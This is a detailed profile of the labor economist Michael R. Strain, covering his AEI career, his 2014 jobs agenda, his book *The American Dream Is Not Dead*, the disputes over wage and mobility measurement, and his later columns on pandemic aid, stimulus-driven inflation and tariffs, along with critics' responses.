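# Michael R. Strain: career, economic writing and public views

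## From the New York Fed and the Census Bureau to AEI

Michael R. Strain is an American labor economist. As of December 2026, he directs economic policy studies at the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a center-right think tank in Washington, where he holds the Paul F. Oreffice chair in political economy. He teaches at Georgetown University and is a contributing columnist for the Financial Times. General readers are most likely to know him for *The American Dream Is Not Dead*, his 2020 book disputing the view that typical American workers have stopped getting ahead.

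Legislators and journalists often ask for his views. The Aspen Economic Strategy Group's profile *Michael R. Strain* lists over 50 scholarly articles, over 400 essays and columns, and testimony before six House and Senate committees. He also sat on the National Academies committee that reported on AI and the future of work. He probably attracts some of this interest because he is a conservative who criticizes his own side. AEI's list of his latest work, printed above Strain's post *Fernández-Villaverde Awarded the Barry Prize* (2026), includes autumn columns titled "Trump's Economic Agenda Wasn't Republican Enough" and "Trump Has Failed to Listen to Voters on Inflation."

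A few terms come up throughout his work. Real wages are wages adjusted for inflation, so they measure what pay can buy. Productivity growth is the yearly rise in output per worker or per hour worked, and over long periods it largely determines how fast real wages can rise. The main official American measure of unemployment includes people who have no job, could start one and have looked for one in the past four weeks, so a person who gives up looking is no longer counted.

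### Education and government posts

Strain earned a bachelor's degree at Marquette University in Milwaukee, a master's at New York University and a PhD in economics at Cornell. His page on RePEc, an index of economics research, lists the doctorate as completed in 2012. By then he had been working in government research for seven years.

Strain started in 2005 as an assistant economist in the macroeconomics research group at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. He wrote the oldest paper on his RePEc list there in 2007 with Donald Morgan, an economist at the bank. They studied how households fared after Georgia and North Carolina banned payday loans, the small, expensive loans that borrowers repay from their next paycheck. People in those two states bounced more checks, complained more about lenders and debt collectors, and filed for bankruptcy more often than people in states that still allowed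 the loans. Morgan and Strain read this as evidence against the idea that payday lending is a debt trap, though two states are a small sample for that conclusion.

In 2008 Strain moved to the Center for Economic Studies, the research arm of the Census Bureau, and in 2011 he became administrator of the New York Census Research Data Centers. A research data center is a secure site where outside economists can work with records that the law forbids the Bureau to publish. The Bureau must first approve the project, and the researcher must take an oath of confidentiality and work on the Bureau's computers. Bureau staff check every table before it leaves the site so that nobody can identify a person or company from the results.

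The attraction is the microdata, the individual records behind published totals and averages. Records that link workers to their employers let an economist follow one person's pay from job to job and see what was happening at each firm. Strain used such records to study whether firms with volatile fortunes also pay volatile earnings, in a paper he issued at AEI in 2013 and published in a journal in 2017. He could not have answered that question with published averages, because one worker's raise and another's pay cut cancel out in them.

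### AEI and other affiliations

AEI is a private nonprofit founded in 1938 and funded mainly by donations from individuals, foundations and companies. It takes no institutional positions. Its scholars publish under their own names and can contradict one another, so Strain's opinions are not AEI policy even though he runs one of its main departments.

Strain joined AEI as a research fellow in 2012 and was using the title "resident scholar" by early 2014. He became deputy director of economic policy studies in 2015 and director in 2016. He previously held a chair named for Arthur F. Burns, the Federal Reserve chairman of the 1970s, and moved to the Oreffice chair sometime between 2023 and early 2026. The Federalist Society's speaker biography, *Michael Strain*, gives the Burns title alongside a book he published in 2023, while the Aspen group was using the Oreffice title by February 2026. Many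 organizations still use the old title, including the Munk Debates in its biography, *Michael Strain*.

He is professor of the practice at Georgetown's McCourt School of Public Policy. The school's *Michael Strain* also lists him as a research affiliate of the Institute for Research on Poverty at the University of Wisconsin and a member of the Council on Foreign Relations and the National Academy of Social Insurance. He has been a research fellow of IZA, an international network of labor economists, since August 2017, according to IZA's *Michael R. Strain*. The Bonn institute that built the network is now in liquidation, and a research institute in Luxembourg coordinates the network. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences elected him a member in 2026, in a class of 252 announced on April 22 in its *Electing New Members* (2026).

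### Reform conservatism and the 2014 jobs agenda

Strain first drew wide attention as a reform conservative, part of a Republican policy movement of the early 2010s that promoted conservative policies for working- and middle-class families. The movement's best-known statement is *Room To Grow* (2014), an essay collection by Hess, Kelly and colleagues that covers topics including schools, the safety net, energy and family policy. Strain wrote the chapter on employment.

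He was particularly concerned about long-term unemployment, officially defined as looking for work for 27 weeks or more without finding it. In a column excerpted in Equitable Growth's *Weekend Night Thoughts on the Rhetoric of Policy Argument Today*, he called it "a national emergency" and told conservatives to deal with it before they reformed the tax code. He had sketched a program in May 2013, and he published the full version in the quarterly National Affairs as *A Jobs Agenda for the Right* (2014). National Review reported on the attention it got, including from Senator John Thune, a South Dakota Republican.

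The essay opens with the state of the labor market four years into the recovery from the Great Recession. Unemployment stood at 7 percent in November 2013. Adding people on the margins of the labor force and part-timers who wanted full-time work raised the figure to 13.2 percent. More than 4 million people were long-term unemployed. Some economists attributed the fall in employment to an aging population and to young people staying in school, but Strain pointed out that the employment rate for ages 25 to 54 was also still far below its pre-recession level.

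Strain's first proposal was public spending, which was awkward for a conservative. He opposed another short-term stimulus because he thought governments rarely get the timing or the content right. But employment was recovering so slowly that projects lasting several years would still be useful, and interest rates were low. He wanted infrastructure that would be worth building in any economy, such as highway repairs and transit from poor neighborhoods to commercial centers. To keep the debt stable, he also wanted to restrain middle-class entitlements and tax breaks.

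The right disliked this most. RedState's *incentives to work* (2014) warned that infrastructure money tends to end up with unions, and that Strain would need weaker unions before he could have better roads. Daniel Mitchell of the libertarian Cato Institute went further in *The Best Way for Politicians to "Create" Jobs Is to…Get Out* (2014), writing that many of the ideas "could have been uttered by Harry Reid or Nancy Pelosi," then the Democratic leaders in Congress. He argued that government can inject money only after taxing or borrowing it from someone else. That argument is strongest when the economy is already using its workers and savings fully. Strain's case rested on their sitting idle, which Mitchell's column does not directly address.

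On monetary policy, Strain wanted the Federal Reserve to treat its 2 percent inflation target as an average and accept anything from 1 to 3 percent. In practice, the Fed was treating 2 percent as a ceiling. It had said it would not consider raising interest rates until unemployment fell to 6.5 percent, and Strain would have lowered that threshold to 6 percent. He also wanted the Fed to keep buying long-term bonds, which many conservatives expected to cause runaway inflation. Strain thought their fear was exaggerated, and he was right for the rest of the decade, when inflation mostly stayed below the target. He conceded that winding down the purchases would be tricky, and that a Fed that went too far could endanger its political independence.

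Then comes a run of more familiar ideas, most of them only a few sentences long:

- Cut back occupational licensing. The average cosmetologist trained for 372 days to get a license and the average emergency medical technician for 33. The left had little quarrel with this one. David Callahan of the progressive think tank Demos, reviewing the *Room To Grow* chapter in *Here's a Conservative With Some Good Ideas for Getting People Back to Work*, Callahan's blog post, added that many licensing laws also shut out people with felony convictions.
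- Reform disability insurance, so that it stops being a permanent alternative to work for people who could hold a job. The share of working-age adults on the program doubled between 1989 and 2009, to 4.6 percent, and applications rise and fall with unemployment. Strain does not say how he would separate those who can work from those who cannot, which is the hard part.
- Give permanent residency to immigrants who earn American graduate degrees in science, engineering or mathematics. One in four engineering and technology firms founded between 1995 and 2005 had an immigrant among its founders. RedState's writer had doubts here too.
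- Pay unemployed people a modest cash bonus when they find work, and pay benefits monthly in place of weekly, so that someone who starts a job early in the month keeps the whole payment. Strain expected the bonus to shorten brief spells of unemployment and to do little for long ones. He came back to the question years later, in a study with Duncan Hobbs of an Idaho bonus program that appeared in 2026.
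- Reduce the cost of hiring and of starting a business, through a temporary cut in capital-gains tax on new investment, lighter regulation, help for long-term unemployed people who want to start firms, more drilling on federal land, and right-to-work laws, which bar contracts that make workers pay union fees. Strain's reasoning on the last was that unions raise the cost of employing people. Callahan would have gone the other way and made unions easier to form, so that employers had to pay better.

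Strain gave most of his space to three less familiar ideas. One was to help people move. In 2012 unemployment was 11.1 percent in Nevada and 3.1 percent in North Dakota, yet only about half as many Americans moved between states each year as two decades earlier. He proposed sending unemployed workers a two- or three-page summary of job markets around the country. He also proposed a subsidy for the long-term unemployed in areas with weak job markets. It would cover most of the cost of a move of at least two hours' drive, perhaps with a low-interest loan for the rest. People who stayed would also benefit, because fewer people would apply for each vacancy.

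His main evidence was a Hamilton Project study in which displaced workers who moved were about twelve percentage points more likely to be working again than those who stayed, after adjustment for age, education and family circumstances. That gap probably overstates what a subsidy would do, because people who move often have a job lined up already or are more determined to find one, and the study could not adjust for that. Strain himself raised the conservative objection that the policy cuts community ties and could drain a place like Detroit of residents. He answered that eligibility was so narrow that too few people would leave to do serious damage.

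Strain's most contentious idea was to let employers pay the long-term unemployed less than the federal minimum wage of $7.25 an hour for at least their first six months. He argued that skills fade during a long spell without work and that people entering a new industry are slow at first. Employers are also wary of hiring the long-term unemployed. In an experiment with fictitious résumés, economists found that applicants received fewer interview callbacks the longer they had been out of work. Strain reasoned that a firm expecting $4 of output an hour from a worker would not pay $7.25, but might try the person out at $4. The law already had exceptions, including $4.25 an hour for workers under 20 in their first 90 days. Strain also wanted a permanently lower minimum for young workers.

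Nobody can support a household on $4 an hour, so Strain paired the lower wage with a public subsidy or with a larger Earned Income Tax Credit, which tops up low earnings through the tax system. In a newspaper version, *A $4 minimum wage (supplemented, of course) could ease long-term joblessness*, he estimated that the subsidy would cost about $6 billion a year if a fifth of the long-term unemployed took such jobs full time. Reihan Salam, in National Review, described a $4 wage topped up to, for example, $8, while another writer there gave the subsidy itself as $6 an hour. Salam's figure fits Strain's estimate better, because a fifth of 4 million people working 2,000 hours each comes to 1.6 billion hours, and $6 billion divided by that is a little under $4 an hour. At $6 billion, the plan would have cost about a quarter as much as the Democrats' proposal to extend unemployment benefits for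 a year. Strain also supported that extension, which Mitchell attacked for encouraging joblessness.

Strain expected the left to object to the lower minimum wage and the right to object to a new subsidy program. Callahan's complaint about the tax credit also applies here, since taxpayers end up supporting low-wage employers who could be made to pay more themselves. Strain does not address the risk that firms might hire subsidized workers in place of other applicants who were nearly as badly off. He had no trial of such a scheme to point to, so its effect on hiring was a guess based on theory.

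His last proposal was worksharing. An American firm with 100 workers that has to cut its payroll by a fifth will usually lay off 20 people, who each draw about $300 a week in unemployment benefits, or $6,000 in all. Under worksharing, all 100 workers take Fridays off without pay and each draws a fifth of a benefit. The public cost is the same, nobody loses a job, and the firm keeps people who know its business. About half the states had no such program, and firms rarely used it in the rest. Strain wanted every state to offer one and officials to advertise it.

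Callahan liked this idea very much and noted that progressives had long promoted it. Free-market economists are more likely to object, and Strain listed the objections: the best workers may leave for full-time jobs elsewhere, firms may hesitate to hire if layoffs become harder, and recessions may do some good by moving labor to more productive uses. He thought the scheme's voluntary design addressed most of these objections, since a firm that needed to restructure could still lay people off.

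### Research before 2020

The minimum wage soon became the main subject of Strain's academic work as well. In an early paper, published in Economic Inquiry in 2017, he, Brady Horn and Johanna Catherine Maclean tested whether a higher minimum wage makes workers healthier, as it might if better pay buys better food and medical care or relieves stress. They used less-skilled workers' survey answers about their health from 1993 to 2014, comparing changes in states that raised their minimum wage with changes in states that did not. They found little sign that overall health improved. Employed workers reported somewhat less mental strain, but some measures got worse, especially among unemployed men. The comparison depends on the two groups of states having otherwise followed similar trends, which is the usual point of dispute in minimum-wage research.

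Economists who study the minimum wage can often reach different answers by choosing different comparison states or years, and readers cannot easily tell how many versions an author tried. In 2017, Strain and Jeffrey Clemens, his most frequent co-author, responded by publishing early estimates of how recent state increases had affected employment and committing to how they would analyze data that did not yet exist. They then reported results through 2016, 2017 and 2018 as each year's data became available.

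## The American Dream Is Not Dead (2020)

Templeton Press published *The American Dream Is Not Dead (But Populism Could Kill It)*, a short book for general readers, at the end of February 2020. Strain argues that wages, incomes and upward mobility have all risen for typical Americans over roughly three decades, if measured properly. This argument also depends on the choice of years and measures. Populists in both parties tell voters otherwise, and he fears that voters who believe them will undo the gains by supporting more redistribution and regulation from the left, and barriers to trade and immigration from the right.

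Strain acknowledges the towns that globalization left behind, failing schools, the opioid crisis, rising suicide, and the stagnant wages of men without a high school diploma. But he complains that Americans are "confusing pockets of real struggle in American life with the broader canvas," as quoted in William Luther's review for the Independent Institute.

### Wages, starting years and price indexes

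The book's best-known figure is a 34 percent rise since 1990 in the average real wage of production and nonsupervisory workers, broadly the private-sector employees who do not manage others. People who say wages have stagnated often use the same official series. They get a different answer because they start earlier and adjust for inflation with a different price index.

In *Have Wages Stagnated for Decades in the U.S.?*, Strain (2022) measured wage growth up to February 2022 from two starting dates. Using the consumer price index (CPI), the most familiar measure of inflation, he found that the average wage was only 0.7 percent higher than in February 1973, a gain of 18 cents an hour. He agreed that this counts as stagnation. Measured from July 1990 with the same index, the gain was 21 percent. Both figures are correct because real wages fell for about two decades and then recovered. They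 imply that a wage worth $100 in 1973 was worth about $83 in 1990 and just under $101 in 2022.

Switching to the personal consumption expenditures index (PCE) raises the gain again, to 39 percent since July 1990. The two indexes differ here by less than half a percentage point of inflation a year, but that adds up over 31 years. AEI's *Four Shocking Truths About the American Economy* gives the book's own figures, which end in 2019, as about a fifth using the CPI and about a third using the PCE.

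Strain prefers the PCE mainly because it better tracks how shoppers respond to prices. If strawberries become expensive, people buy more raspberries, and an index that misses the switch overstates the rise in their cost of living. The Federal Reserve also prefers the PCE, and the Congressional Budget Office uses it to study wages over time. One drawback for this purpose is that it includes spending by third parties that does not come out of workers' wages, such as the health insurance premiums that employers pay.

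He gives several reasons for starting in 1990. It was a business cycle peak, so comparing it with another strong year does not exaggerate growth. Few of today's workers had jobs in 1973, and inflation adjustments get less reliable over longer periods. He also thinks it is misleading to average two decades of decline with three of growth. He acknowledges the decline. In *American workers are doing great. They could be doing even better*, Strain (2024) put the average wage at $22.78 an hour in November 1972 and $20.86 in November 1992, both in 2024 dollars.

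Strain objects to starting from 1973 because wages were at a high point, which makes later years look poor. But starting from 1990 makes almost any later year look good, because real wages were then near the bottom of their long slide, even though the economy was at a peak. His argument for describing the two periods separately is stronger, and his critics' own figures support it. The Economic Policy Institute's *Wage growth is slow regardless of which deflator is used* shows the median wage in 1996 at 2.3 percent below its 1979 level on a version of the CPI and 0.5 percent above it on the PCE. Both indexes show little or no real growth over those 17 years, and both show growth afterwards.

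Strain had already made the wage argument in a 2019 column, which drew replies from the left. Kevin Drum, in Mother Jones' *An Honest Look at Worker Pay* (2019), accepted the column's figure of 32 percent wage growth but noted that this is only about 1 percent a year, and that national income grew three times as fast. The comparison with national income exaggerates how far pay lagged, because national income also grows when there are more workers.

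The economist Jared Bernstein made a stronger case in *Pushing back gently but firmly on Michael Strain's non-stagnation argument*, which the United Steelworkers reposted. Bernstein agreed that low and moderate wages had grown, but mostly in short periods when employers were competing hard for workers, such as the late 1990s. Between those periods, wages were flat for years, whichever index one uses. Bernstein also argued that people judge their pay by whether it covers child care, health care and housing, so people whose low pay rises can still struggle. Strain's figures do not measure this. The two agree on the value of tight labor markets, and Strain later called a hot economy the best tool for increasing upward mobility.

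### Household income

Wages are only part of household income, so Strain also uses Congressional Budget Office income data from 1990 to 2016. He reports three measures, each broader than the last.

| Real income, 1990 to 2016 | Median household | Poorest fifth |
|---|---|---|
| Market income: pay, employer health insurance, business, capital and retirement income | +21% | +44% |
| The above plus Social Security, Medicare, unemployment insurance and similar benefits | +28% | +34% |
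| The above plus Medicaid, food stamps and similar aid, minus federal taxes | +44% | +66% |

On the broadest measure, the typical household is clearly better off, and the poorest fifth gained more than the middle. But market income at the median rose only about 0.7 percent a year. Government benefits and changes in federal taxes account for more than half of the 44 percent gain. A supporter of the safety net could cite the same table as evidence that public programs produced much of the gain, which is awkward for a book that warns against proliferating entitlements. Some of the added income is health coverage, which a family cannot spend on rent.

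The group of middle-income households has shrunk over the long run. If its income boundaries are fixed in real dollars, this is mostly because households have moved above the upper boundary. The result is less cheerful if the boundaries rise with the national median, because the low-income group has also grown somewhat by that measure.

Strain does not think inequality explains the public's gloom. The Gini coefficient, the standard measure of inequality, fell by about 7 percent after taxes and transfers between 2007 and 2016. In his 2024 essay, he argues that if the government had seized a tenth of top incomes after the financial crisis and burned the money, inequality would have fallen and workers would have been no better off. He blames the pessimism partly on periods when pay fell. The real median wage dropped after the crisis and did not regain its 2007 level until 2014.

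### The hollowing out of the middle

Strain agrees with the populists that traditional middle-class jobs are disappearing. In *The Middle Class Is Changing, Not Dying*, an essay that covers the same ground as the book, he uses figures from David Autor, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In 1970, low-wage occupations made up 31 percent of employment, middle-wage occupations 38 percent and high-wage occupations 30 percent. By the mid-2010s the middle-wage share had fallen to 23 percent, a decline economists call the hollowing out of the middle.

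He attributes it mostly to technology and only partly to trade. Assembly-line workers, bookkeepers and bank tellers earned middling wages for carrying out a fixed series of steps accurately, and computers and robots do exactly that. A custodian's job was safer, although it paid less, because a machine had trouble telling a messy pile of papers from trash. Managers and other well-paid professionals relied on judgment and persuasion, which were also hard to program. (Strain has since used this history in arguing about AI.)

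High-wage occupations absorbed the lost share, growing to 46 percent of employment, while the low-wage share did not increase. Strain calls this "a story of upward mobility," but employment shares cannot establish that because they compare different people in different decades. Econofact describes a worse outcome for one large group, urban workers with a high school education or less, who shifted from middle-income production and office jobs into lower-paid services, transportation and laboring. Both accounts can be true, since the workforce as a whole was becoming better educated.

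Strain also finds growth among middle-wage occupations. He divides the middle third of occupations by pay in each year from 2000 to 2018 into two groups. The "old middle" consists of production, construction and clerical jobs, including welders, machine setters, meat packers, typists and file clerks. The "new middle" consists of all other occupations in that wage range. The distinction comes from the economist Harry Holzer, whom Strain credited in a 2019 column, *America's Middle Class Shows Signs of Life*, carried by Transport Topics.

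The old middle shrank from about 10 percent of total employment to 8 percent, and the new middle grew from about 10 percent to 12.5 percent. Its fastest-growing occupations include:

- sales representatives, truck drivers, event planners, and heating and air conditioning mechanics
- health technologists, massage therapists, social workers, and marriage and family counselors
- paralegals, computer support specialists and audiovisual technicians
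- chefs and head cooks, food service managers, and managers of personal service workers

Strain thinks these jobs probably need a little more education and experience than the old ones, and more social and technical skill. The middle of the labor market is not vanishing, at least on this definition. The figures do not follow individual workers from one job to the next, so they do not show whether a laid-off machine setter can become a paralegal.

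### Absolute mobility

For the mobility chapter, Strain uses the Panel Study of Income Dynamics, a University of Michigan survey that has followed families since 1968 and keeps tracking children after they form their own households. As he explains in *America Is an Upwardly Mobile Society*, he took people who were in their 40s between 2013 and 2017, averaged their family income over their 40s, and compared it with their parents' income at the same stage of life. He adjusted for inflation and household size.

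About 73 percent of the people Strain studied had higher incomes than their parents, a measure economists call absolute mobility. The share was 86 percent among those who grew up in the poorest fifth of families and 76 percent in the next fifth. The figure for the poorest fifth is encouraging, though a low parental income is also the easiest to exceed. Strain notes that Black Americans are noticeably less mobile than white Americans, and that he did not report results by race.

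Strain is less sure about relative mobility, which concerns rank. About 36 percent of children from the bottom fifth were still there as adults. He writes that he does not know what to make of this, since one can stress the third who stayed or the two-thirds who left. Luther thought Strain conceded too much, because 36 percent is much closer to the 20 percent that pure chance would leave at the bottom than to the 100 percent that a rigid class system would. Strain prefers absolute mobility because everyone can gain at once, whereas a person can rise in rank only if someone else falls.

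The best-known research on absolute mobility is far gloomier. Chetty, Grusky and colleagues (2016), in *The Fading American Dream*, combined census and survey data with tax records. A summary by co-author Jimmy Narang gives the result: about 90 percent of children born in 1940 went on to earn more than their parents, against 50 percent of those born in the 1980s. Several differences in method separate that 50 percent from Strain's 73:

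- Strain's subjects were born between about 1964 and 1977. The 50 percent is for a later generation, which reached adulthood around the time of the Great Recession.
- Chetty and colleagues compared incomes at about age 30. People now spend longer in school and marry later than their parents did, so a comparison at 30 catches many of them before their household income has caught up.
- Families have become smaller, so the same income supports fewer people. Strain adjusts for this and the 50 percent figure does not.
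- Chetty and colleagues used the CPI, which makes the parents' incomes look larger in today's money than the PCE does.

Adjusting for household size substantially raises the estimated share of people who are better off than their parents. FREOPP's *The New Chetty Bomb* cites earlier estimates from the same Michigan survey, for people aged about 40, that put the share at 67 percent without the adjustment and 84 percent with it. When Strain adjusted the estimate by Chetty and colleagues for household size and changed the price index, it rose from 50 to 67 percent, close to his own estimate. The adjustment is reasonable for measuring living standards, but it also counts a couple as better off if they had fewer children because they could not afford more.

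Even on Strain's estimate, the share of children who end up worse off than their parents has more than doubled since the 1940 generation, as Wells King of the conservative group American Compass pointed out in First Things' *American Scream*. Strain asks readers to choose between a living dream and a dead one, which King called a false choice that obscures the trend. King seems right, because Strain has good evidence that most people in their 40s are ahead of their parents, and Chetty and colleagues have good evidence that getting ahead used to be more common. Brookings' *Fewer Americans are making more than their parents did* adds that the decline was especially large for people who grew up in the middle class.

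The policy implications differ too. Strain wants faster growth above all. According to Narang's summary, faster growth alone could not restore absolute mobility to its old level, but sharing current growth as equally as it was shared for the 1940 generation would reverse more than 70 percent of the decline.

### Dissent and reviews

Strain gave two columnists space in the book to disagree. E. J. Dionne, a liberal, argued that the left is voicing justified anger about inequality and that social mobility is higher in European social democracies. He wanted a return to something like the New Deal consensus, and objected that starting in 1990 leaves out the effects of Ronald Reagan's presidency. According to Samuel Gregg's review, *Markets, populism and a fading American dream*, Strain replied that looking further back does not overturn his conclusion that wages and incomes have grown for decades.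 That conclusion holds for the years since 1990, but it leaves open who was responsible for the bad years before then.

Henry Olsen, writing from the right, accepted much of the evidence but said that it missed the conservative populists' point. They are concerned about men with little education, many of whom stopped working after factories closed. Strain answered that losing a factory job at 45 is a real setback, but that these men can return to work with effort. Richard Morrison, reviewing the book for the Cato Institute, called Olsen's essay "less a refutation and more of a pivot." Olsen's point is stronger than that suggests. Wage statistics cover only people who have jobs, so rising wages cannot show that men who have left the labor force are doing well.

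Other reviewers questioned whether income is the right measure. King cited an AEI survey in which over four in five Americans considered family life and the freedom to choose how to live important to the American Dream, while just under half said the same of a successful career or of living better than their parents. Strain had said he concentrated on economics because it is central to the dream, but many of the survey's respondents apparently did not see it that way. Kling, in *Who Is Living the Dream?*, suggested looking at whether immigrants still get ahead and whether young people can still marry and buy a house in the suburbs.

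Robert VerBruggen, a conservative journalist, complained that the book says little about how populism would do the damage its subtitle warns of. Strain does offer two explanations. One is that populism leads to bad policy, particularly protectionism, which he criticized at greater length in later columns. The other is that people who keep hearing that the game is rigged will aim lower, work less and therefore earn less. The second explanation is plausible, but it is a claim about behavior that can't be tested with figures on wages and mobility.

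The reviews by Luther, Gregg and Morrison were favorable, and all three appeared in outlets that generally support free markets. The jacket carries an endorsement from the Harvard economist Gregory Mankiw and excerpts from published reviews, but it is weaker evidence of the book's reception because publishers pick the most favorable lines. The distributor's page, for example, quotes Luther's praise and omits his criticism. The Political Economy Project's *Is the American Dream Still Alive?* (2024) describes a later debate between Strain and David Leonhardt of the New York Times, whose 2023 book argues for the stagnation view.

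### Wages and mobility since 2020

The pandemic reached the United States within weeks of the book's publication and temporarily wrecked the job market Strain had praised. Wages for the lowest-paid workers then grew strongly. Strain had reported a 36 percent rise in inflation-adjusted wages since 1990 for workers at the tenth percentile, who earn less than about 90 percent of the workforce. By February 2022, he put the rise since 1990 at 50 percent.

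More recent data are weaker. The Economic Policy Institute's *Low-wage workers faced worsening affordability in 2025 as wage growth stalled* found that real wages fell for low-wage workers in 2025, after five years of historically fast growth, while middle- and high-wage workers made modest gains. Brookings' *Has pay kept up with inflation?* (2026) found that nearly all measures of real pay were higher in mid-2026 than before the pandemic, but that average hourly earnings had fallen for two quarters in a row. The Bureau of Labor Statistics reported that real average hourly earnings decreased 0.7 percent in the year to September 2026. These declines make the book's optimism less persuasive, though one bad year does not undo three decades of growth.

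The dispute over method also continues. The Pew Research Center calculated in 2026 that median weekly pay rose from $482 at the end of 1999 to $1,040 at the end of 2025. The 1999 figure is equivalent to $928 in 2025 dollars using the CPI, or $852 using the PCE, so real pay rose 12 percent by the first measure and 22 percent by the second. Both increases average less than 1 percent a year. Pollin, in *Wage Stagnation vs. Living Wages for U.S. Workers Today*, still starts in 1973 and finds that the average nonsupervisory wage rose from $29.15 to $30.13 by 2024, in 2024 dollars, while productivity rose 150 percent. Strain responds to such comparisons by arguing that the question should be whether a group's pay follows that group's own productivity, which economy-wide figures cannot show.

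Strain wrote in his mobility essay that people care most about whether today's young will move up. Corinth and Larrimore (2026), in *Has Generational Progress Stalled?*, offer some evidence on this, using income after taxes and transfers at ages 36 to 40. Millennials' real median household income was 20 percent higher than the previous generation's. Generation X had gained 16 percent, the Baby Boomers 26 percent and the Silent Generation 36 percent. Corinth and Larrimore attribute the slowdown largely to women's working hours, which stopped growing. They also find robust progress among Millennials under 30, but largely because they relied more on their parents. The paper compares the medians of whole generations, so it does not show what share of Millennials out-earn their own parents.

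## Research and columns on economic policy, 2020 to 2026

Strain was an established columnist before the pandemic began, writing for Bloomberg's opinion pages by August 2017 and for National Review by that October. He later moved to Project Syndicate, which distributes commentary to newspapers around the world. Basis Point Insight, an Indian financial site, ran his December 2025 column on the cost of living three days after its Project Syndicate date. The Financial Times column is his newest role. He may have started it later in 2026, since it is missing from his February author note on the Indian site, but this is weak evidence.

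Some of Strain's columns are about the state of the American right. In November 2025 he accused Trump's movement of helping some of the ugliest forces in politics move toward the mainstream. In February 2026, according to a summary by Basis Point Insight, he urged traditional conservatives and Christians to speak up against the Holocaust denier Nick Fuentes and against "post-liberal" writers who want to impose their religious views on others.

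In 2021, Strain and Jeffrey Clemens published the main result of the minimum-wage project they had committed to in advance, in a paper for IZA and the National Bureau of Economic Research. They found that large state increases had reduced employment among low-skilled people by about 2.5 percentage points, while small increases had no clear effect. As in Strain's earlier study of workers' health, the result depends on the states being otherwise comparable.

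### The Paycheck Protection Program

The Paycheck Protection Program was the main federal aid to small firms during the pandemic. It made roughly $800 billion in loans over 2020 and 2021, and the government forgave a loan if the firm spent most of it on payroll. In most industries, only firms with 500 or fewer employees could apply.

Strain studied the program with Glenn Hubbard, a Columbia University economist who had chaired George W. Bush's Council of Economic Advisers. Using business records from Dun & Bradstreet, a credit-data company, they compared firms below the program's size limit with firms above it, before and after the program opened. If the two groups would otherwise have fared alike, any gap that opened afterwards measures the effect of eligibility. Simply comparing borrowers with other firms would mislead, because firms that applied may have been in worse trouble or better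 connected to a bank.

In "Has the Paycheck Protection Program Succeeded?", published in the fall of 2020, Strain and Glenn Hubbard concluded that the program had substantially increased small firms' employment, financial health and survival. They compared firms on either side of the program's 500-employee eligibility limit. The design is sensible, but its results apply best to firms near the limit, and few borrowers were that large. The average loan in 2020 was only about $100,000.

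David Autor, whose figures on middle-wage jobs Strain had used in his book, judged the Paycheck Protection Program less favorably. In *The $800 Billion Paycheck Protection Program* (2022), he and nine co-authors estimated that the program preserved 2 to 3 million job-years, where a job-year is one job kept for one year. Each job-year cost the government $169,000 to $258,000, several times what a typical worker earns. Only about a quarter to a third of the money went to workers who would otherwise have lost their jobs. Most of the rest went to owners, shareholders, creditors and suppliers.

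The two studies are compatible, and their disagreement is mostly about cost. A program can help firms a great deal and still be a very expensive way to save jobs. Cost per job also leaves out whatever the country gained from keeping firms in business. Autor and his co-authors blamed the waste on the government's inability to identify which firms were in distress, and thought that other rich countries had better systems for doing so. The worksharing programs that Strain had promoted in 2014 would have supplied part of such a system, since they pay only for hours that workers lose.

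### The 2021 stimulus

In early 2021, Strain was among the first economists to warn that President Biden's proposed $1.9 trillion in relief was too large for the shortfall in the economy and could cause inflation. Congress had approved about $900 billion in further relief in December 2020. Strain had applied much the same test in 2014, when he supported more public spending because millions of workers were idle.

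Lawrence Summers, a former Democratic Treasury secretary, made the best-known version of this calculation. In February 2021 he estimated the shortfall in output at about $50 billion a month, falling to $20 billion by the end of the year, and the stimulus at around $150 billion a month. If the shortfall declined steadily, it would total about $420 billion for 2021, less than a quarter of Biden's package. This comparison somewhat overstates the excess, because households save part of what they receive and the government would spend some of the money in later years. But the difference between the stimulus and the shortfall was too large for these adjustments to close easily.

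The administration replied that doing too little was the greater danger. Treasury Secretary Janet Yellen and others were thinking of the slow recovery after 2009, which had also worried Strain. Congress passed the package in March. Unemployment fell from above 6 percent to 3.9 percent by December, much faster than in the previous recovery. Consumer prices rose 7 percent over the year, and annual inflation peaked at 9.1 percent in June 2022.

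Strain was right that the stimulus raised inflation, and the remaining dispute is over how much. In Project Syndicate's *Why Trump Has an Affordability Problem* (2025), he estimated that it added around three percentage points to underlying inflation in 2021. Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco had reached a similar number in 2022 by comparing the United States with other rich countries. But their estimate covered all pandemic support, including what Congress passed under Trump, while Strain attributes about the same amount to a single law.

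In a 2023 study, Ben Bernanke and Olivier Blanchard gave more weight to energy prices, food prices and shortages. They found that an overheated labor market contributed little to inflation at first, though its effect was likely to last longer. The stimulus was still partly responsible, since some of the shortages arose because households had more money to spend on goods.

Strain's three-point estimate also accounts for less of the rise in prices than he suggests. In the same column, he wrote that Trump was right to put much of the blame on Biden for prices being nearly 25 percent higher than five years earlier. At the Fed's 2 percent target, prices would have risen about 10 percent over that period, so three points is roughly a fifth of the excess. The stimulus may well have added to inflation in 2022 too, but he gives no figure for that.

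### Tariffs and manufacturing

Strain makes a similar complaint about Trump. "In both instances, the president caused a non-trivial share of the inflation," he told Fortune (2025). Consumer prices were rising at 2.3 percent a year when Trump launched his tariffs in April 2025, and at 3 percent in September.

In his December column, Strain pointed to foods whose prices people notice. Over the year to September, coffee had gone up 19 percent, beef 15 percent, frozen juice 10 percent and bananas 7 percent. Trump removed some food tariffs in November, which Strain took as a near-admission that they had raised prices. Prices had also risen because bad weather hurt coffee harvests abroad and the American cattle herd was the smallest in decades. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent argued that tariffs raise prices once and do not cause continuing inflation. That is a fair point about the inflation rate,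 but shoppers still keep paying the higher price.

In *Protectionism Is Failing and Wrongheaded*, a 2024 essay for the Aspen Economic Strategy Group, Strain argued that the tariffs and industrial policies adopted since 2017 had failed to achieve their goals, and that those goals were wrong. The evidence on jobs from Trump's first term mostly supports the first claim. The Federal Reserve economists Aaron Flaaen and Justin Pierce found that the 2018 and 2019 tariffs reduced manufacturing employment on balance. The tariffs protected some factories from foreign competitors, but they raised the cost of imported parts and materials for many others, and foreign governments retaliated against American exports.

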